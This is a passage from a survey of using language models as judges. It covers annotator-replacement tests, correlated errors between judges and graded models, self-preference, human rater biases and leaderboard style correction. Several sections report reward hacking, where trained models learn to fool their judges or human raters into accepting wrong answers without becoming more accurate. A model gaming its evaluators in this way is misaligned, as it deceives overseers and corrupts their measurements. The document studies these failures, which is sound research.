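Calderon and colleagues propose a replacement test, which measures whether a model represents a group of annotators at least as well as a member of that group does.

1. At least three people and the model label the same 50 to 100 randomly chosen examples.
2. The researchers set one person aside. For each example, they calculate what share of the remaining people gave the same label as the model, and what share gave the same label as the person set aside. For numerical ratings, they measure how far each is from the others' ratings instead.
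3. They count how often the model did at least as well as that person, as a share of all examples, and call the result ρ_f. The share of examples on which the person did at least as well as the model is ρ_h. A draw counts towards both.
4. A statistical test checks whether ρ_f is reliably greater than ρ_h − ε. The allowance ε reflects the time and money that the model saves.
5. The researchers repeat this for every person and correct for having run several tests, since more tests mean more chances of a lucky win.
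6. The model passes if it beats at least half of the people.

Suppose the model matches the other annotators better than annotator A does on 20 of 100 examples, worse on 15 and equally well on 65. Then ρ_f is 0.85 and ρ_h is 0.80. With an allowance of 0.1, the p-value is about 0.007, so the model beats A. Without the allowance, the p-value is about 0.2, so the five-point lead could easily be luck. A large enough allowance lets a model pass even if it does slightly worse than the people it replaces, so a researcher should choose the allowance before seeing the results.

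To compare judges, Calderon and colleagues average ρ_f over the annotators. The average is the probability that the model's label is as good as or better than a randomly chosen annotator's, which is easier to interpret than a kappa.

They tried six models and four prompting methods on ten datasets. At least one combination passed on nine of the datasets. This count is generous, because trying many combinations gives a researcher many chances to find one that passes.

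The original test requires the same people to label every example, but crowdworkers often label only a few, and many datasets don't record who gave which label. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) is a version that works without this information. It repeatedly draws a random sample of examples and three human labels for each, calculates the agreement among the people, replaces one label per example with the model's, and calculates agreement again. By default, the model passes if the researchers can be statistically confident that the swap increases disagreement by less than 10%. If human agreement is 0.60, disagreement is 0.40 and must stay below 0.44 after the swap, so agreement must stay above 0.56.

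Omar and colleagues applied the test to 18 models and 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. The models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset with the standard prompt, and in 95 with the best prompt for each. Whether a model passed depended most on the task. About 100 examples were often enough to show that a model passed, so researchers have little reason to skip the test on a new task.

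A model that passes the test preserves what the annotators have in common. If they all share a blind spot, a model with the same one will pass more easily. The result also depends on who the annotators are. On the SummEval summaries, a test against the crowdworkers would probably reject both Narayanan's judge and the experts. Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2, but that rule would not have exposed the problem, because the crowdworkers agreed with one another well enough to meet it. They also warn that a model can pass while misrepresenting a minority of the annotators, and suggest running the test separately for each group where that matters.

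### Is human agreement a ceiling?

A judge can agree with people more often than two people agree with each other, although researchers often treat human agreement as the upper limit. Suppose that on every choice between two answers, each person independently has a 90% chance of picking the one most people prefer. Two people then agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). A judge that always picked the more popular answer would agree with each person 90% of the time, because only the person would sometimes pick the other answer.

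The same reasoning applies to the 2023 result. If two people agree on 81% of choices and judge independently, no grader can agree with them on more than about 89%. GPT-4 agreed with people on 85%, which is more than another person did but less than the maximum. This is consistent with GPT-4 following majority opinion fairly well, but it does not show that GPT-4 was right more often than people.

Several judges have since agreed with human ratings more closely than individual people did. In Bavaresco and colleagues' collection, GPT-4o's recipe ratings correlated at 0.78 with the pooled human ratings, while a single person's ratings typically correlated at 0.65. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) compared 54 models with people on 1,994 items, each with three human annotations. The average kappa between two people was 0.801. By the benchmark's criteria, 23 models fell within the human range and four were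 above it.

One of those four, Mixtral 8x22B, had a kappa of 0.813. It came last among the 21 judges that Norman and colleagues tested on JudgeBench, where the labels mark which answer is correct. Scoring above the human level on one task is evidently a poor predictor of how well a model will judge on another.

He et al. built a score in which 0 stands for random ratings and 1 for the agreement between people, with more weight given to items on which people agree. Three judges scored above 1 on code readability. The researchers don't conclude that these three rate readability better than people do, partly because people agreed only slightly more than random ratings would on that task.

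Human labels limit the improvement that an agreement study can detect. GPT-5.4 came out almost two years after GPT-4o, yet their kappas on MT-Bench are nearly identical, at 0.457 and 0.451. On JudgeBench, GPT-5.4 reached 0.606 and GPT-4o only 0.309. A judge that detects an error most people missed loses marks if human preferences are treated as the correct answers, just as a better search engine loses marks for finding a document that the assessors overlooked.

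Zheng and colleagues went back to raters whose votes had differed from GPT-4's and showed them its reasoning. The raters found it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. Some had probably made a mistake at first and others may have deferred to a confident explanation, but the experiment could not show which. An independent check, such as a known correct answer, could distinguish them.

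A judge can therefore be better than human agreement alone can establish. A high score against the human labels can justify using the judge in place of that panel on that kind of task, but it cannot show that the judge is more accurate than the panel.

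## Whether model judges share the errors of the models they grade

An agreement score gives a judge's error rate but doesn't show which answers it misjudges. A judge that misses the same share of every model's mistakes scores all the models too high but still ranks them correctly. If the judge tends to make the same mistakes as one of the models, it gives that model an advantage.

### How shared errors distort a comparison

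Suppose models A and B each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly, and a judge grades them without an answer key. The judge accepts 63 (90%) of each model's correct answers. It also accepts a wrong answer when it would have made the same mistake. It shares 60% of A's errors and 20% of B's, so it accepts 18 of A's 30 wrong answers and 6 of B's 30.

Score for A = 63 + 18 = 81

Score for B = 63 + 6 = 69

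The judge scores A 12 points higher than B, although the two models are equally accurate. B would have to answer about 87 questions correctly to match A's score. Adding questions would only make the false lead look more certain.

Measuring the judge's overall accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem either. The judge correctly grades 75 of A's answers and 87 of B's, an average of 81%, which looks respectable next to the agreement rates researchers usually report. To find the problem, researchers would have to check the judge against known answers for each model separately.

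Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose each judge's errors have variance σ² and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of r. The error in the average score of n judges then has a variance of

(σ² / n) × (1 + (n − 1)r).

For m independent judges, the variance would be σ² / m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that the panel is worth:

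m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

Nine judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.1 are equivalent to five independent judges. At a correlation of 0.5, they are equivalent to only 1.8, and adding more judges cannot raise that number above 2. This calculation covers only errors that vary from answer to answer, not a bias that all the judges share.

### How much models' errors overlap

Shared errors are easy to count on multiple-choice tests because the tests have an answer key. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used answers from two public leaderboards. On Stanford University's Helm, 71 models had answered 14,042 questions, and on Hugging Face's leaderboard, 349 models had answered 12,032. Two accurate models often agree because both are right, so Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often they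 chose the same wrong option.

When two models both answered a Helm question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Helm questions have three wrong options, so random choices among them would match a third of the time. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, pairs of models matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

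Two models can share more wrong answers than random choice would produce even if their training was not similar. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so two strangers might choose the same one. A mistake in the answer key would also make two models look wrong together when both were right. It is therefore hard to say how much of the overlap comes from similar training. The cause matters less to someone using a judge, because the judge accepts a tempting wrong answer either way.

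Choosing a judge from a different company only partly reduces shared errors. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, models from the same company chose the same wrong option 6.6 percentage points more often, and models with the same base architecture 7.6 points more often. On Helm, a shared company added only 2.2 points, while accuracy had a much larger effect. Kim and colleagues estimate that two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average matched about 13 points more often than two average ones. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, chose the same wrong option 99.9% of the time, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two models.

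In 2025, Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, but they used a different measure. They also examined how this similarity biases model judges. Kim and colleagues describe the measure as adjusting for the models' accuracy, treating two different wrong answers as a disagreement, and using the probability that each model gives to every option.

Models also share errors on tasks without a single correct answer. Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well résumés matched job descriptions and compared the ratings with their own hand-assigned ones. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the differences from the human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65. Nine judges with errors that similar would provide about as much information as 1.5 independent ones. The correlation probably overstates how much the models' errors overlap,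 because every model is compared with the same human rating. If the person rated one résumé too harshly, all the models will look too generous on it.

Kim and colleagues then tested how shared errors affect evaluation. They took the most accurate model from each company on Helm and used its answers as the key for grading the others. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, and underrated more accurate ones. The underrating is the same effect as the cap on scores that Soboroff described for search engines. Kim and colleagues recommend checking each combination of judge and model against known answers.

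### Self-preference

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs or those of related models. Panickssery et al. (2024) and Wataoka et al. (2024) both discuss it, and many researchers now try to avoid it by using a separate model as the judge.

A judge that gives its own answers higher marks isn't necessarily biased, since those answers may be better. Checking this requires an independent measure of quality. Patwardhan and colleagues compared their automated grader with experts' verdicts and found it least dependable on capable models from OpenAI, which also developed the grader. Kim and colleagues used an answer key and found that some judges substantially overstated the accuracy of models from the judge's own company.

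Kim and colleagues compared only the chosen options, so their judges never read the other models' writing and could not have recognised or favoured a familiar style. Shared wrong answers were enough to produce the extra credit, so hiding which model wrote an answer, or rewriting it in a neutral style, would not remove this part of the problem.

### Two designs, similar mistakes

A judge with a different design might make different mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested this by comparing two "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted verdict and write no text, with three inexpensive LLM judges that reason before answering. The decision models were TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, and the LLM judges were GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. All five judges applied the same criteria to outputs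 from seven benchmarks with human labels, and each gave 5,003 verdicts.

The two kinds of judge mostly made the same errors. Where Jev was most confident but disagreed with the human label, 96.0% of the LLM judges' verdicts matched its answer, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. More expensive models from the same three companies made these errors too.

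"Wrong" here means different from the human label, and some of the difference probably reflects different scoring conventions. Most of the tasks used graded scales, and on six of the seven sets of such tasks, Jev and all three LLM judges gave lower scores than people on average. The judges read criteria that Rao and Callison-Burch wrote for the study, while the human raters followed each benchmark's original instructions. The raters may also have shared unwritten habits.

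The effect was largest on essays by English learners. Jev's score exactly matched the human label only 13.4% of the time, while an individual rater matched the other raters' rounded average 51.4% of the time. Rao and Callison-Burch had also rounded half-way averages up when they made the labels. Nearly half the essay labels came from such averages, so a judge that chose the lower of two equally defensible scores would often count as wrong.

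A judge that scores every system too low by the same amount will still rank them correctly. Shared errors are more serious on yes-or-no criteria or in close comparisons, where they can change which system wins. They also limit the value of a second judge, which is useful mainly when it is right where the first was wrong.

### When the judge supplies the reward

Training a model on a judge's verdicts can create new shared errors, because it also rewards wrong answers that the judge fails to detect. In the example above, suppose developers train B with the judge's approval as the reward. B still answers 70 questions correctly, but its mistakes change until the judge accepts 27 of its 30 wrong answers. B's score rises from 69 to 90 with no gain in accuracy.

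Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, measured this effect in small models. "Judge hacking" means winning more of a judge's approval without doing better work. Wang trained models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on school-level maths problems, using judges that saw each problem and solution but not the correct answer. Wang had the correct answers and so could check the judges' approval against them.

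The table shows the smaller model's results on 200 problems held out from training, at the start and after 150 training steps.

| Judge | Correct answers | Answers the judge accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 33% → 9% | 68% → 100% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 33% → 25% | 57% → 91% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 33% → 33% | 47% → 58% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 33% → 30% | 60% → 88% |
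| OLMo 2, 7 billion | 33% → 21% | 59% → 94% |

Acceptance rose in all 11 combinations of model and judge for which Wang recorded it. Average accuracy did not rise by more than 4 points in any of the 12 combinations tested. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted one solution with an ordinary arithmetic mistake, in which every step was correct except the last, which added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31.

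Wang repeated the training with the correct answers as the reward. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose by 5.4 points, so the judges seem to have limited its improvement. The smaller model showed no clear gain even with correct answers, so its flat result under the best judge can't be attributed to the judge. But its accuracy stayed at about 32% with correct answers, which suggests that the weaker judges caused its falls to 9% and 21%.

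Wang found that a judge's quality may matter more than the capability gap between the judge and the model it trains, though some researchers expect a judge to fail when it is the less capable of the two. Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training tended to accept fewer wrong answers by the end of it, with a rank correlation of −0.69. In one planned comparison, the pair with the larger capability gap reached the chosen level of judge hacking 3.5 times sooner. Wang tested twelve combinations of judge and model, which is too few to separate the two explanations, and nearly all the judges were at least as large as the model they trained.

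Across model families, a judge's size alone was a poor guide to how many wrong answers it came to accept. Wang used a scale from 0, where a judge accepts no more wrong answers than before training, to 1, where it accepts all of them. After the 0.5-billion-parameter model trained against judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters from three families, the judges scored 0.37, 0.67 and 0.85.

These were small models doing arithmetic. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied open-ended requests with a much larger final judge. Because there was no answer key, the researchers used OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b as the "gold standard". They trained smaller judges to predict its scores from 0 to 9. Some of these judges gave a score immediately, and others reasoned first. The researchers then used each judge to train other models, and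 gpt-oss-120b graded the results.

As training continued, the judges that scored without reasoning kept giving the models higher scores, while gpt-oss-120b began giving them lower ones. The reasoning judges appeared to avoid this familiar failure, because the models trained with them also received very high scores from gpt-oss-120b.

Liu and colleagues read the answers and found that the models were earning those scores by misleading the judge, even though the researchers had already added safeguards against such answers to its instructions. The same approach worked on a popular public benchmark with GPT-4.1 as the judge. There, a model with only 8 billion parameters beat Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of creative writing comparisons and ranked above considerably stronger models such as o4-mini.

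The gold standard in this experiment was a language model, so its approval could not show that the answers were good. Anyone who looked only at the scores would have concluded that reasoning judges produce much better models. GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b come from the same company, so the result might not carry over as well to another company's judge.

An agreement study would have given little warning. After training, the two kinds of small judge differed much less in how closely they matched gpt-oss-120b on a fixed set of answers than in how they affected a model that was adapting to them.

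### What people notice and judges miss

Some errors are hard for a judge to detect because the judge and the model that made them lack the same knowledge. *JuICE* (2026), a benchmark from the South Korean university KAIST, Google and Universitas Gadjah Mada in Indonesia, tests this with cultural errors. It contains 1,050 stories, creative ideas and pieces of advice that models wrote for users in the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh.

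One story used the scent of jasmine to make an Indonesian city seem pleasant, but Indonesian readers associate the scent with funerals and ceremonies. Another put a character in a Bangladeshi coffee shop where local readers would expect a roadside tea stall. Both details are possible, so checking facts might not expose the problem.

Two native speakers and two model judges independently marked errors in each piece. Native speakers then checked the marked passages, and an error entered the dataset only if everyone who checked it agreed. The researchers used the resulting 7,470 errors to test ten models as judges. The main measure was F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of errors a judge finds with the share of its reports that are correct. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, at 0.51, followed by GPT-5.5 at 0.50.

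Gemini and GPT models had helped find the errors, so newer versions of them may have had an advantage. No judge caught more than 48% of the errors that people had found on their own. Judges did best on straightforward language mistakes and factual inaccuracies. The six strongest judges caught 36% to 72% of the straightforward language mistakes, but 19% to 31% of the cases of missing cultural context, such as leaving out something that local readers would consider essential.

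Overall accuracy can hide this weakness. In a second test, judges had to say whether a particular sentence contained an error. Claude Opus 4.7 was right 85% of the time because most sentences had no errors, but it caught only 24% of the faulty ones.

The native speakers also missed many errors. They found an average of 2.26 per response, while the finished dataset has about seven. The two model judges found most of the rest, which people recognised as errors only when asked to check. But errors that required cultural interpretation made up 46.5% of those people found, compared with 39.1% for Gemini and 24.0% for GPT. Many of the annotators came from universities, so a broader group might have noticed different errors.

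The evidence from medicine is less specific. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, reviewed 134 studies published between January 2023 and February 2026. Studies that compared model judges with experts often found moderate to strong agreement, though it varied substantially between tasks. Average agreement is only partly reassuring in medicine, because a rare mistake such as a wrong dose may matter more than dozens of well-phrased sentences.

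The studies also give little idea of how independent the judges were. OpenAI models served as judges in 90 of the 134 studies, and GPT-4o was the most common judge. In their healthcare review, Li and colleagues warn that a judge may share failures with the model it evaluates. Only six studies gave the judge outside evidence, such as clinical guidelines or patient records, that could have exposed a shared misconception. Most work on clinical decisions concerned diagnosis, screening and mental health, and only five studies focused on clinical safety and quality.

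In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published results on tasks that require judgement (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). The tasks included scoring philosophical arguments and designing AI evaluations that METR's researchers could use. The models were worse than people at scoring the arguments, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. METR's staff did not consider any of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

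*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) also reports that models have recently improved at designing evaluations. METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas every model had been "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. This is consistent with the first result if a design can meet a minimum standard and still not be worth adopting. METR has few judgement tasks, so it is hard to predict how quickly models will improve on them.

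Only the philosophy task tests grading directly. A philosophical argument has no answer key, so that result depends on whose scores METR treated as correct. Designing an evaluation requires the related skill of knowing what is worth measuring. Neither task shows whether the judge makes the same mistakes as the model it grades, but in both kinds of work researchers would have trouble noticing if it did.

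### Stronger judges, reference answers and mixed panels

Defenders of model judges can reply that these gaps will shrink as judges improve. Wang's results give this view some support, since larger judges within a family accepted fewer wrong answers after training. The progress METR reports in evaluation design also supports it.

The results for cultural errors are less encouraging, because larger models did not always find more of them. GPT-5.5 found 52% of all the errors in *JuICE*, compared with 23% for the smaller GPT-5.4 mini. But Claude Opus 4.7 found slightly fewer than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 (36% and 39%), and Gemini 3.1 Pro found slightly fewer than the smaller Gemini 3 Flash (55% and 58%). Opus and Pro still had better overall scores than these smaller models because they raised fewer false alarms.

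As models improve, they can also share fewer errors while their remaining errors become more alike, as the results from Kim and colleagues suggest. Suppose a later version of model A answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and a later judge shares 80% of its errors instead of 60%. The judge now accepts 8 wrong answers, down from 18. Its scores are more trustworthy overall, but it misses a larger share of the remaining mistakes. That trade would probably suit a developer choosing between two chatbots, but it might not suit a hospital looking for rare, dangerous errors.

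Giving the judge a reference answer addresses the problem more directly, because the judge no longer has to work out the correct answer itself. Wang's comparison shows the potential benefit, since the larger model improved with correct answers as the reward but did not clearly improve with any judge. However, that experiment used correct answers instead of a judge, and most open-ended tasks have no single correct answer.

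Other kinds of extra information have had mixed results. *JuICE* tried checking individual claims against Wikipedia and Google Search, but F1 was only 0.20 and 0.12 respectively, probably because many cultural errors aren't false claims. Giving a judge definitions and examples of the error types raised the share of errors it found from 34% to 39%, but it also produced more false alarms, so F1 rose only from 0.43 to 0.44. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, judges that scored immediately failed to train strong models even when given rubrics written by gpt-oss-120b.

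A mixed panel should at least dilute each judge's preference for models from its own family. Rao and Callison-Burch cite a 2024 finding by Verga and colleagues that panels of smaller judges from different companies can reduce bias. Only 18 of the 134 healthcare studies combined several judgements in this way. One study in that review had judges read one another's verdicts before voting on which system was best at removing identifying details from medical records. Their votes matched the reference ranking better than independent votes did, so sharing verdicts can help even though it makes the judges less independent.

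Mixing models has helped less with errors that nearly every model makes. Rao and Callison-Burch calculated what would happen if a decision model handled the verdicts it was confident about and passed the rest to an LLM judge. Even when they chose the confidence cut-off using the human labels, which a real user wouldn't have, accuracy was at most 2.7 points higher than the best single judge's. With more expensive LLM judges as the second stage, the largest gain was 1.7 points.

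Using a judge with different training may help more than using one from a different company. Perplexity built the Decider by further training an ordinary language model, Qwen3.8-27B. On the learners' essays, it matched the human score 47% to 51% of the time, depending on the question format, close to the 51.4% for individual raters. The three inexpensive LLM judges, each from a different company, matched it 14% to 30% of the time.

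## Whether human raters share the training pipeline's blind spots

Human raters may not be independent of the process that produced the model, although the case for using them depends on that independence. They may have the same tastes as the people who supplied the preference data, or the same tendency to favor confident writing. They may vote on a public leaderboard that developers have already tuned their models to win. Some may ask a language model to do the rating for them.

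Even a strong shared bias wouldn't make human raters redundant if they still caught errors that a model judge missed. Suppose a model gives 100 wrong answers, and a human panel and a model judge each accept 40 of them. If their errors are independent, both will accept about 16 of the answers, so together they will catch about 84. If both accept the same 36, together they will catch 64, only four more than either catches alone. The panel's error rate is 40% in both cases, so it doesn't show how much the panel adds to the model judge. That depends on how many errors both miss, which studies of rater bias rarely report.

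### Shared tastes

In an early test of shared tastes at OpenAI, Ouyang and colleagues found that contractors who had supplied no training data liked the trained model's answers about as much as those who had. These held-out labellers came from the same vendors as the original contractors but had not taken the screening test. In a related check, the researchers split the original contractors into five groups, trained reward models on the preferences of four, and used them to predict the fifth group's choices. The predictions were right 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for contractors whose preferences the models were trained on.

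The small drop suggests that the reward models hadn't simply memorised a few people's quirks, but it doesn't show that the held-out labellers were independent judges of quality. Two groups may agree because an answer is good or because both like the same style, and recruiting more people from the same vendors can't separate the two explanations.

Raters from a different population would make a better test. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) comes close to one, analysing about 137,000 French-language votes on 116 models, cast on Compar:IA, a comparison site backed by the French government. The use of bold text and the variety of vocabulary were the two features most consistently associated with votes. French voters therefore seem to respond to presentation, as voters on mainly English-language sites do. But the analysis doesn't compare them with the people who supplied any model's preference data.

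A panel can also be geographically broad but narrow in education and age. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard with voters on six continents, but 88.6% of them have a college degree and their median age is 31. Tastes differ between groups, as they did between the experts and crowdworkers in Narayanan's study of news summaries, so choosing raters carefully should reduce this kind of overlap in blind spots.

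On a public leaderboard, the people who test a model may also have helped to train it. Developers whose models appear on Chatbot Arena receive many of the prompts that visitors type and can obtain some of the votes. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the site's data and Google 19.2%. They don't show how much of this data either company used for training. If a company did train on it, later votes on the site would partly measure how well the model had learned that audience's tastes.

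### Confident mistakes

People with different tastes can fall for the same kind of wrong answer. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of crowdworkers rate the overall quality of model outputs and another mark ten kinds of error in them. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality rating most. Factual errors and misstating information from the request lowered it much less.

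The researchers then varied the tone of the answers by giving the models hidden instructions to write either authoritatively or cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic. Because a change of tone might also change the facts, they checked a sample of the answers themselves. Crowdworkers reported fewer factual errors than the researchers found, and the gap was wider for assertive answers. Crowdworkers also thought the cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, but the researchers found that they contained fewer, apparently because they were shorter and made fewer claims.

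Deliberately changing the tone gives stronger evidence than noticing that confident answers get good ratings. But the researchers who checked the facts knew what they were testing, and the models date from 2023. Hosking and colleagues offer only tentative evidence that preference training makes the problem worse. Llama 2, which Meta had trained on a lot of preference data, sounded more assertive than the other models at the same rated quality.

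In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) directly tested the effect of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the kind of preference training that OpenAI used in 2022. They trained small models on two tasks with known answers. In one, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a short program. People then judged whether the outputs were correct, without knowing whether they came from the model before or after preference training.

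| Task and source of the training reward | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training | Change in overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained on ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | +6.0 points |
| Reading, reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% | +9.4 points |
| Programming, passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | +14.3 points |

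The models' accuracy barely improved. To make the comparison fair, Wen and colleagues calculated acceptance rates only from questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

The raters weren't careless. For the reading task, the researchers recruited 35 people with relevant experience, many of them teachers, writers or editors. They had three minutes per question and typically used all of it. For the programming task, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes per program and could run the code. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them.

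The raters could run the code, but this didn't protect them from error because they wrote only a few simple tests. The trained model had been rewarded for passing simple tests, and its wrong programs could pass all of the raters' tests too. Its code was also harder to read. In one example, its program passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3% for the original model's program, but the original's mistake was much easier to spot.

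Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later found serious problems with the training. The code for the reading task had cut the passages so short that, according to a check with GPT-4o, 86% to 88% of the questions could no longer be answered from them. The reward model was never given the passages. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with Chatbot Arena preferences, the model could do little except guess and sound convincing, and it learned to give the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

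They then ran a corrected version with the full passages, a newer model and an instruction to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they went back to the shortened passages and kept the other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy didn't fall as its reward rose. In the programming task, about a third of the problem descriptions had also been cut short, and a limit on program length may have encouraged the dense code that raters struggled to read.

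Chandna and colleagues re-ran only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the human ratings. They accept that training for approval can reward models for misleading people. The original ratings still show that people accepted more wrong answers from the particular models tested, but they are weak evidence about the effects of ordinary preference training.

The corrected experiment suggests that shared blind spots are most likely to grow when the reward can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Without that distinction, training rewards the model for sounding right instead of for becoming more accurate, and a rater who can't check the answer either will probably approve it. Much open-ended work, such as a long legal memo, is closer to this case.

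Surface features still sway human raters, even with newer models and more expert raters. The lawyers in *JudgmentBench* tended to choose longer answers, although a test with planted factual errors would be clearer evidence of this. Help from a model can lead people to notice more, as it did for the native speakers in *JuICE*.

Model judges have a similar weakness. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer et al., 2025) found that they prioritized style over factual accuracy and safety. In *Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2025), crowdworkers, experts and model judges compared deliberately flawed answers. Answers with factual errors received higher ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes.

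Wu and Aji then had both groups rate each quality separately instead of giving one overall verdict. This significantly improved the model judges' evaluations, especially of factual accuracy, but made no significant difference to the crowdworkers'. The model judges may have been able to detect many of the errors but given them too little weight, whereas the crowdworkers didn't know that the statements were false. If so, the two groups had the same bias for different reasons, and a better rubric would correct it only in the model judges.

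Machine translation researchers had already encountered this problem. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (Saphra, Cho and colleagues, 2023) describes how vague questions about preference led raters to reward fluent translations over faithful ones. Asking about fluency and accuracy separately helped, but raters' scores for the two still tended to correlate. Saphra and colleagues recommend measuring whether people can use the text for a concrete task, such as answering questions about a document after reading its translation.

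### Votes as a target

Leaderboards based on users' votes turn approval into a public score that developers compete to raise. Answer length is strongly associated with that score. On Scale AI's leaderboard, an answer 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) longer than the other answer won 67% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. In *RSI Arena* (2026), which compares people's votes on ten models with benchmark results, the longer answer won 72% of 999 decisive votes.

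Longer answers may win because they are better. To separate style from content, leaderboard operators add style to the Bradley–Terry model that turns votes into scores. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains the method that Chatbot Arena adopted. The chance that model A beats model B becomes

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ_A − θ_B + γz))).

As before, θ is a model's strength. The new term z is the difference in style between the two answers, and γ is how strongly votes depend on that difference. For length, z starts as

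(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B),

so a gap of 20 tokens counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens (0.33) than between answers of 500 and 520 (0.02). LMSYS then rescales the values so that it can compare length with other features, and estimates every θ and γ together from the votes.

The estimated γ for length was 0.249. Suppose A wins 60% of its votes against B, and its answers are always one rescaled unit longer but otherwise have the same style. A's total advantage is 0.405 in log-odds. The correction attributes 0.249 of that to length and leaves 0.156 for the model itself, so A would win about 54% of votes if the answers were equally long.

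Correcting for length, headers, lists and bold text changed the rankings considerably. GPT-4o mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, a 2025 extension by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, added emoji and emotional tone to the correction.

The estimates for individual features are hard to interpret because the features tend to occur together. Length had by far the largest effect in the LMSYS analysis, but in *RSI Arena*, lists and bold text had larger coefficients than length. *What Wins a Vote?* also finds that many of the associations overlap. A long answer usually has more room for lists and bold text, so the apparent effect of each feature depends on which other features the analyst includes.

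Style correction also cannot show whether voters are wrong to prefer a feature. LMSYS gives the example of an answer that explains its reasoning step by step, which may be both longer and better. Correcting for length could then remove credit for real quality. In *RSI Arena*, the models' scores still correlated at 0.72 with the typical length of their answers after style correction, down from 0.78. The correction may have missed part of the bias, or the models that wrote more may also have been better. Separating these explanations would require an experiment that changes length while keeping the content fixed.

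Style correction helps even less with factual blind spots. If voters don't notice a false citation, their votes won't reflect it, so adjusting for length or formatting can't account for it.

New ways of collecting votes also bring new biases. In May 2026, Arena, the company that now runs Chatbot Arena, began counting comparisons that interrupt an ordinary conversation, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier replies. Arena could correct for both biases with extra terms of the same kind because it knew what to look for.

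### Selective submission

A developer can also raise its score by testing many versions of a model and publishing the best. Singh and colleagues found that Meta tested 27 private versions on Chatbot Arena before it released Llama 4. Developers didn't have to publish the scores of versions they discarded.

The highest of several noisy scores is usually too high, even when the models are identical. Singh and colleagues showed this noise by submitting the same model twice under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of roughly 20 points. If that is a 95% interval, the best of ten identical copies would score about 17 points too high on average, and the best of 27 about 22 points.

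The simulation in *The Leaderboard Illusion* suggests larger gains, but its figures conflict. A summary of the findings gives a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions, while the main text gives about 50 points from testing twenty. LMArena, as the leaderboard's operator was then called, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores. It estimated the real gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes came in. It also pointed out that the two identical models' scores were within each other's margin of error.

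The difference between the identical models' scores was noise, as LMArena said, but a developer allowed to pick the higher score would still have gained from it. The gain shrinks as each version receives more votes. LMArena said that if a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, the released model's score would be marked as provisional until the model had collected 2,000 new votes. This should remove most of the gain from luck.

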